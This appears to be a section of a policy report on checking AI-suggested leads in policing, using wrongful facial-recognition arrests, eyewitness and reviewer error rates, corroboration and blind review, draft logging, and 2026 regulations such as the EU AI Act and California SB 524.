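Wrongful arrests after facial recognition show how police have reviewed software-suggested matches in real investigations. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. The details below come from her complaint, which ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises, and the defendants may dispute them.

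A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of thefts from banks in the Fargo area. An investigator in West Fargo ran the picture on the card through facial recognition software, which returned a social media photo of Lipps as a potential lead. A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest. The complaint does not allege that he used the software himself.

Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. She was then transferred to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She and her lawyer then produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car.

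Some of the evidence against the match was already available to the police. The complaint alleges that the woman on the banks' surveillance video had a different build, facial features and tattoos. The identity card was also a reason for caution, because a forger can put anyone's photograph on a fake card. Even a perfect match to the picture might not have identified the woman who carried it. But the bank records were not in the file, so somebody had to ask for them.

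Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson write in Techdirt that people treat the probabilities AI systems produce as certainties. That may be what happened here, but the complaint alleges that the police knew a match should not be the only basis for charging someone and went ahead anyway. If the allegation is true, telling officers that the software can be wrong would not have been enough.

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software linked him to a theft of watches and a security contractor then picked him out of six photographs. The contractor had seen only the shop's video, not the theft itself, so she was repeating the software's comparison of a face with a recording. Her identification made the case appear to have a witness as well as a software match.

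Three problems in these cases probably apply to LLMs too. A search returns whoever fits best, so a reviewer who checks whether the candidate fits will usually find that she does. Officers can drop the label "potential lead" when they pass a candidate's name to another officer or force. And the facts that would clear someone may be in records the investigators never requested.

Anyone can compare two faces, though people often do it badly, but assessing an LLM match based on 40 posts and a tenancy record takes an hour. An LLM can cite each source, which makes some errors easier to find than with a facial match alone, but it can also invent supporting details. Neither case can be used to estimate how often police review fails, because wrong candidates whom officers rejected do not lead to lawsuits.

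### How often people identify the wrong person

Without machines, police would still rely on witnesses, who are often wrong. Valentine, Pickering and Darling (2003) studied 640 witnesses who attended 314 real identity parades in London. About 40 per cent identified the suspect, 20 per cent identified one of the volunteers standing beside the suspect, and 40 per cent identified nobody. So about one in three witnesses who picked someone chose a person the police knew to be innocent. Some of those who picked the suspect may also have been wrong.

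Witnesses are much more accurate under good conditions. A review by John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) found that when a witness is highly confident at the first fair test, well over 90 per cent of identifications of a suspect are correct, provided that about half of suspects are guilty. Confidence expressed later is less informative, because witnesses become surer when they learn that the police agree with them.

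People are also unreliable when they review possible matches that a computer suggests. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed participants a photograph and a list of similar faces that an algorithm selected from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the lists with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, so training or selecting reviewers helps. The value of the Home Office's assurance that trained staff check every match therefore depends heavily on which staff do the checking.

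These rates cannot be compared directly with the LLM results in earlier sections, because an identity parade, a passport search and a search through anonymous accounts are different tasks. They do show that a tool with a 10 per cent error rate could improve on current practice. A fair comparison would test the tool and the people it would assist or replace on the same cases.

The volunteers in an identity parade are known to be innocent, so a witness who guesses will often pick one of them and reveal the guess. In England, a parade with one suspect must include at least eight other people, so a witness who picks at random would choose an innocent suspect at most one time in nine. A list of candidates from an LLM usually includes nobody known to be innocent, although a police force could add such people.

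This protection weakens if software chose the suspect for his appearance. Suppose a witness picks the offender 50 per cent of the time when he is present, and picks an innocent suspect 4 per cent of the time in a fair parade. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by 12.5 (50 ÷ 4). If the software found an innocent man because he closely resembles the offender, the witness might pick him 25 per cent of the time, and an identification would only double the odds (50 ÷ 25). If the chance of guilt was 10 per cent before the parade, an identification raises it to about 58 per cent in the fair parade but only about 18 per cent in the parade with the lookalike, even though the witness is equally sincere in both.

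If an LLM links a suspect to a crime by movements or associates, a witness's identification would be better evidence than if the suspect had been selected by appearance. It would lose this added value if the officer first showed the witness the model's account of what the suspect had done.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

A police force can add a second reviewer to catch errors the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors.

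In a hypothetical set of 100 false links, something in the file contradicts 70 of them, such as a conflicting date of birth. The other 30 are consistent with the file, and only outside evidence would reveal the error. Each reviewer reads the file and catches 80 per cent of the 70 visible errors.

The first reviewer catches 56 (80 per cent of 70) and leaves 44, of which 14 are visible and 30 are not. The second catches 80 per cent of the 14, or about 11, and leaves about 33. After n such reviewers the number of false links left is:

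30 + 70 × 0.2ⁿ

A third reviewer would bring it to just under 31, and no number of further readers could bring it below 30.

The first reviewer caught 56 per cent of the false links, and 33 per cent remained after the second review. If the second reviewer had also caught 56 per cent, independently of what the first had missed, about 19 per cent (44 per cent of 44 per cent) would have remained. More remained because both reviewers read the same file.

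The real figure may be higher than 33. One careful person has already missed the 14 visible errors that remain after the first review, so they are probably harder to catch. The second reviewer may also relax because a colleague has approved the case. If he catches only half of them, 37 false links remain. This example also ignores true links that reviewers may reject by mistake.

Now suppose that the second person looks for outside evidence instead of rereading the file, and catches only the errors which that evidence exposes. He might request bank records, such as those that cleared Angela Lipps. He would have to catch 11 of the 30 hidden errors, or about 37 per cent, to do as well as the second reader. If he caught half of them, 29 false links would remain instead of 33.

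## Safeguards between an AI lead and an arrest

A police force can place several checks between a model's answer and an arrest, including looking for evidence outside the file. Each check stops some kinds of false link but not others.

### Linking each claim to its source

The easiest check is to make the model link every factual claim to its source, such as a record number or a time in the recording. If a summary says that Daniel Reed has a burglary conviction, the officer opens the linked record to check. The officer will find no record of an invented conviction, and no point in the interview where a witness gave an invented description.

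The officer has to open the links, because a citation may not support the sentence it follows. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four search engines that used LLMs. About 75 per cent of the citations supported their sentence, and only about 52 per cent of the sentences had full support. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on medical questions. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's statements had no support in the sources it cited.

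Those systems are old, and current models probably do much better. But a long summary is reliable only if the error rate per claim is very low. If 97 per cent of claims have proper support and the errors are independent, a ten-claim summary has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Some unsupported claims are also easy to miss even when the reader has the source open. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project in which researchers gave an AI tool notes on an assault. The notes recorded that the victim did not go to a medical facility, without giving a reason, but the tool wrote in its report that the victim had refused to go. A link would have led to the right line in the notes, but a hurried reader might still have accepted the claim.

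Software can easily check that every quotation appears word for word in its source, but this does not help with paraphrases. Links to sources do not prevent namesake errors, because the link to the burglary conviction opens a real record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Links also do not reveal omissions. If the summary leaves out Reed's petrol receipt, it will not link to it, so somebody has to search the file separately for evidence in his favour.

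### Evidence the model did not supply

The main protection against a well-documented match to the wrong person is independent corroboration, meaning evidence that comes from neither the model's output nor the source behind it. A useful test is whether the evidence would look the same if the model had named the wrong man. The burglar's address in a wrongly merged file would look the same, so it corroborates nothing. A stolen bicycle in Reed's shed, however, would be very unlikely if he had no connection to the thefts.

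Detroit adopted a strict version of this rule in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Police there may not arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The line-up restriction covers what happened to Williams, who was arrested after such a line-up.

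The European Union's rule is looser. Article 26 of its AI Act bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on" a biometric search of recorded footage, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An officer could meet that requirement with almost any additional evidence, including a witness's identification of a lookalike.

Officers also break such rules. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), examined 23 American police departments with detailed records of facial recognition use. Fifteen had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. A department could make this harder by requiring officers to name the corroborating evidence and its source in the warrant application.

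Corroboration takes time, and it can harm the innocent people it is meant to protect, because an officer may need to obtain their bank or phone records to test a weak lead. It also fails if the second piece of evidence is wrong for an unrelated reason.

### A reviewer who has not seen the answer

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through its database, which returned a list of candidates. An examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified the print as another man's. The two colleagues had known the examiner's conclusion before they looked, and the FBI later introduced blind verification in some cases.

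In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that that examiner had matched years earlier in a real case, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The sample is tiny, but it shows that what reviewers know about a case can change what they conclude from the same evidence.

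A blind reviewer of an LLM match would get the anonymous account's posts and a shortlist of profiles, but not the model's choice or its reasons. This would keep the reviewer from being swayed by a persuasive explanation. The reviewer could still be misled by a wrong record in one of the profiles, since the model and the reviewer would read the same record, or by a shortlist that leaves out the right person.

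Blind review requires someone who knows nothing about the case to repeat the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so many of them would have to borrow a reviewer from a neighbouring agency.

Officers who use AI to draft reports could do something similar by writing a few lines from memory before they open the draft. That would record what they remembered before the software's version could influence them, but it would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

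### Planting people known to be innocent

A blind review reveals more if the shortlist, like an identity parade, includes people who could not have committed the crime. A police force could add eight people who were in prison at the time, remove that fact from their files, and count how often reviewers choose one of them.

Suppose reviewers see the tool's candidate alongside eight planted people in each of 200 reviews, and they choose the candidate 60 times and a planted person 40 times. Each planted position is then mistakenly chosen five times on average (40 ÷ 8). If an innocent candidate is as likely to be chosen as any one planted person, at most about five of the 60 choices of the candidate are mistaken.

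That condition is hard to meet because the tool picked its candidate for fitting better than anyone else. Eight random prisoners would be less convincing, so the estimate would be too low. The force should instead plant the tool's closest matches among people known to be innocent.

The same idea can be used to test the tool without a reviewer. If the pool contains only innocent people, any name the tool gives is wrong, so it should abstain. If the tool names nobody in 300 such searches, its true rate of false names is probably below 1 per cent for searches of that kind.

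A police force can plant false sentences in AI-drafted reports and see whether officers remove them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon gave experienced officers reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text, and the exercise had no real consequences, so officers on duty might do better. Axon already sells a product that plants errors, but the Federation of American Scientists cautions that the planted errors are unlike those AI tends to make.

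These tests measure how often a tool or a reviewer makes mistakes, but they cannot show whether a particular lead is wrong. They could also leave a planted sentence in a real case file if an officer misses it and the software doesn't remove it automatically.

### Logs, first drafts and the defence

A defendant can challenge a false link much more easily if he can find its source. Suppose the signed report of the burglary call says that Daniel Reed "was at the rear of the property". With the recording, the first draft and the signed version, his lawyer can see whether the software attributed his brother's words to him or the officer typed the sentence himself. Without the draft, she can show that the report contradicts the recording, but not who made the mistake or whether the same software has made it in other cases. Ferguson points out that the police report is often the only official record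 of an incident.

The defence also needs the questions put to a model and all its answers, including any in which it named no one. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might undermine their case or assist the defence. Neither duty helps if nobody kept the answers. English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a defendant without logs will struggle to produce that evidence.

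Axon's Draft One did not save its first drafts when EFF investigated it. The draft disappeared once an officer had pasted the text into the police report and closed the window. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors.

EFF's argument for keeping Draft One's first draft is stronger than Axon's argument against it. Axon says police have traditionally kept only the final report, and one of its directors compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version as he rewrites. The comparison has some merit, and Hertfordshire's trial showed that keeping every version creates work. But an officer using a word processor revises his own account, whereas with Draft One he edits an account the software wrote. That first draft is also the best evidence of what the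 software got wrong.

Draft One's logs recorded only that an officer had requested a draft, signed an acknowledgement or changed the settings. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports written with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a sentence disclosing the use of AI and could search for those words. Meanwhile, Axon was tracking which reports used Draft One.

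Keeping every draft and prompt also has drawbacks for the prosecution. Calder and colleagues report no consensus in England and Wales on whether police must record, store and list intermediate drafts and prompts. They warn that a long series of drafts may suggest that officers influenced the witness, and that extra disclosure work slows cases in courts that already have a record backlog. Logs still make it possible to discover a wrongful arrest, although they do not prevent one by themselves.

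### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but the relevant ones do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, which include several in law enforcement. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

When the rules apply, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since the police who sought Angela Lipps's arrest allegedly knew that a match was not enough. Police forces must also keep a system's logs for at least six months, a period that may be too short for a case that takes a year to reach trial.

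Article 14 adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for faces in a crowd or in recorded footage. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration and border control, the uses that lead to arrests, if they consider it disproportionate. The article also doesn't require the two people to work blind, so they could repeat the mistake made in the Mayfield case.

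These duties usually won't apply to a general chatbot. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change that. The law firm Freshfields notes that a provider cannot avoid the duties merely by excluding such uses in its terms of service. Under Article 25 of the Act, a police force that repurposes a chatbot to pick out suspects could take on the provider's duties. It is much less clear whether one detective's improvised question would count as repurposing.

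Specialised tools can also fall outside the high-risk category. In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples, a system that singles out suspects from witness descriptions is high-risk, but one that links crimes into a series by the same offender is not, even though it may analyse the same descriptions. If the linking system wrongly connected two burglaries, evidence from one could count against a suspect in the other.

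Since January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police to disclose when a report was written with AI. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with an audit trail. While SB 524 was still a bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Utah requires a disclosure and a certificate that the author checked the report, but the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the law mentions no duty to keep drafts.

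Elsewhere in the United States, safeguards depend largely on local prosecutors. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any narratives written with AI. In Michigan, a small but growing number of police departments are adopting the tools, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. The federal courts' rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025, and under their usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would have little effect on arrests, because the federal evidence rules do not apply to arrest warrants, grand juries or bail, and state courts have their own rules.

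In the United Kingdom, the police chiefs' *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023) sets out principles such as transparency and accountability. In March 2026, Calder and colleagues still saw a gap on the specific risks to cases. Older law fills part of that gap in England and Wales, where investigators, whatever software they use, must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards him, and must keep relevant material.

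| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a general chatbot used by an officer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU oversight and logging duties | Apply from December 2027 | Usually not |
| EU two-person check | Applies from December 2027, with exceptions for police | Usually not |
| California SB 524 | In force | Yes, if it helps write an official report; not if it only suggests a name |
| Utah's AI law | In force | Yes, for reports |
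| US Rule 707 | Not in force | Only if a party offers its output in a federal trial without an expert |
| UK principles and disclosure law | In force | Yes, but without specific instructions |

Officers already use public chatbots. The Federation of American Scientists cites a US immigration agent who wrote reports with ChatGPT, which a judge said "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". The federation wants departments to ban public chatbots explicitly. Departments would still need to enforce a ban, as the unauthorised use of Copilot at West Midlands Police showed.

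### When time is short

Police can fairly object that these checks take time an abducted child may not have, and that some offenders will stay free because investigators can't corroborate a true lead. Nobody has measured how often either would happen with leads from LLMs.

The closest evidence suggests that a fast answer from a model is often of little use. In Semenov and Dorofeev's staged crimes, the models never named the perpetrator, so officers who acted on a name without checking it would have pursued an innocent person.

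Arresting the wrong person can also leave the offender free. The Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, counted 375 Americans whom DNA evidence cleared between 1989 and 2020. In 165 of those cases the real offender was later identified, and those offenders went on to be convicted of 154 more violent crimes. These convictions did not involve LLMs, but stopping at the wrong suspect does the same harm when an LLM supplied the lead.

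A force can reduce the delay by requiring fewer checks before actions that are easier to reverse. When a child is missing, a plausible lead is enough to justify knocking on a door, and officers can look for corroboration while a colleague drives there. The AI Act similarly lets police run a biometric search for a suspect in recorded footage and seek authorisation up to 48 hours afterwards. An arrest is much harder to reverse, as Lipps's months in jail show.

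In routine work, checking may cancel out the benefit of the tool. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the time saved. This is a reason to doubt the tool rather than the review, because if a draft saves time only when nobody reads it properly, the saving comes from accepting its errors.

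### One lead, step by step

Suppose a force wants to know who runs the account that sells stolen bicycles, and its matching tool suggests Daniel Reed. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

1. Before using the tool, the force tested it on accounts whose owners it knew. When the owner was in the pool, the tool named him 60 per cent of the time. When the pool contained only innocent people, it still named someone in 6 per cent of searches. The force expects the owner to be in the pool in one search out of ten. Ignoring the wrong names that the tool gives when the owner is present, a name is therefore right about 53 per cent of the time (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.054)). Reed's name is worth checking, but it is nowhere near grounds for an arrest.

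2. The officer asks whether any of the profiles belongs to the seller, and allows the answer "no one". The system saves her question, the model's version and every answer. Two runs name Reed and one names nobody.

3. She opens each link. Reed and the seller live in the same town and both mentioned a broken wrist on 3 March. The model also cites a conviction for handling stolen goods, but the date of birth shows that it belongs to another Daniel Reed. She rejects it and makes sure that it does not enter this man's file.

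4. A colleague who hasn't seen the answer reads the seller's posts and nine profiles, eight of them planted. He chooses Reed because of the wrist. The model has probably not misread the posts, but he relied on the same posts, so his choice is not independent corroboration.

5. The officer applies for the account's registration details, and her application states that the lead came from a model and is only slightly more likely than not to be right. The phone number on the account turns out to be Reed's. This evidence does not depend on the posts, and it makes the match very likely to be correct.

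6. Owning the account does not make Reed the thief or even the seller, so she looks for evidence in his favour before deciding on an arrest. The buyers' money went to his cousin's bank account, and Reed's employer confirms that he was at work during two of the sales. The cousin sometimes borrows his phone.

7. She does not arrest Reed. The cousin is now a lead, and she needs evidence that ties him to the stolen bicycles and not only to the payments. If prosecutors charge him, his lawyer will receive the saved answers too, including the two that named Reed.
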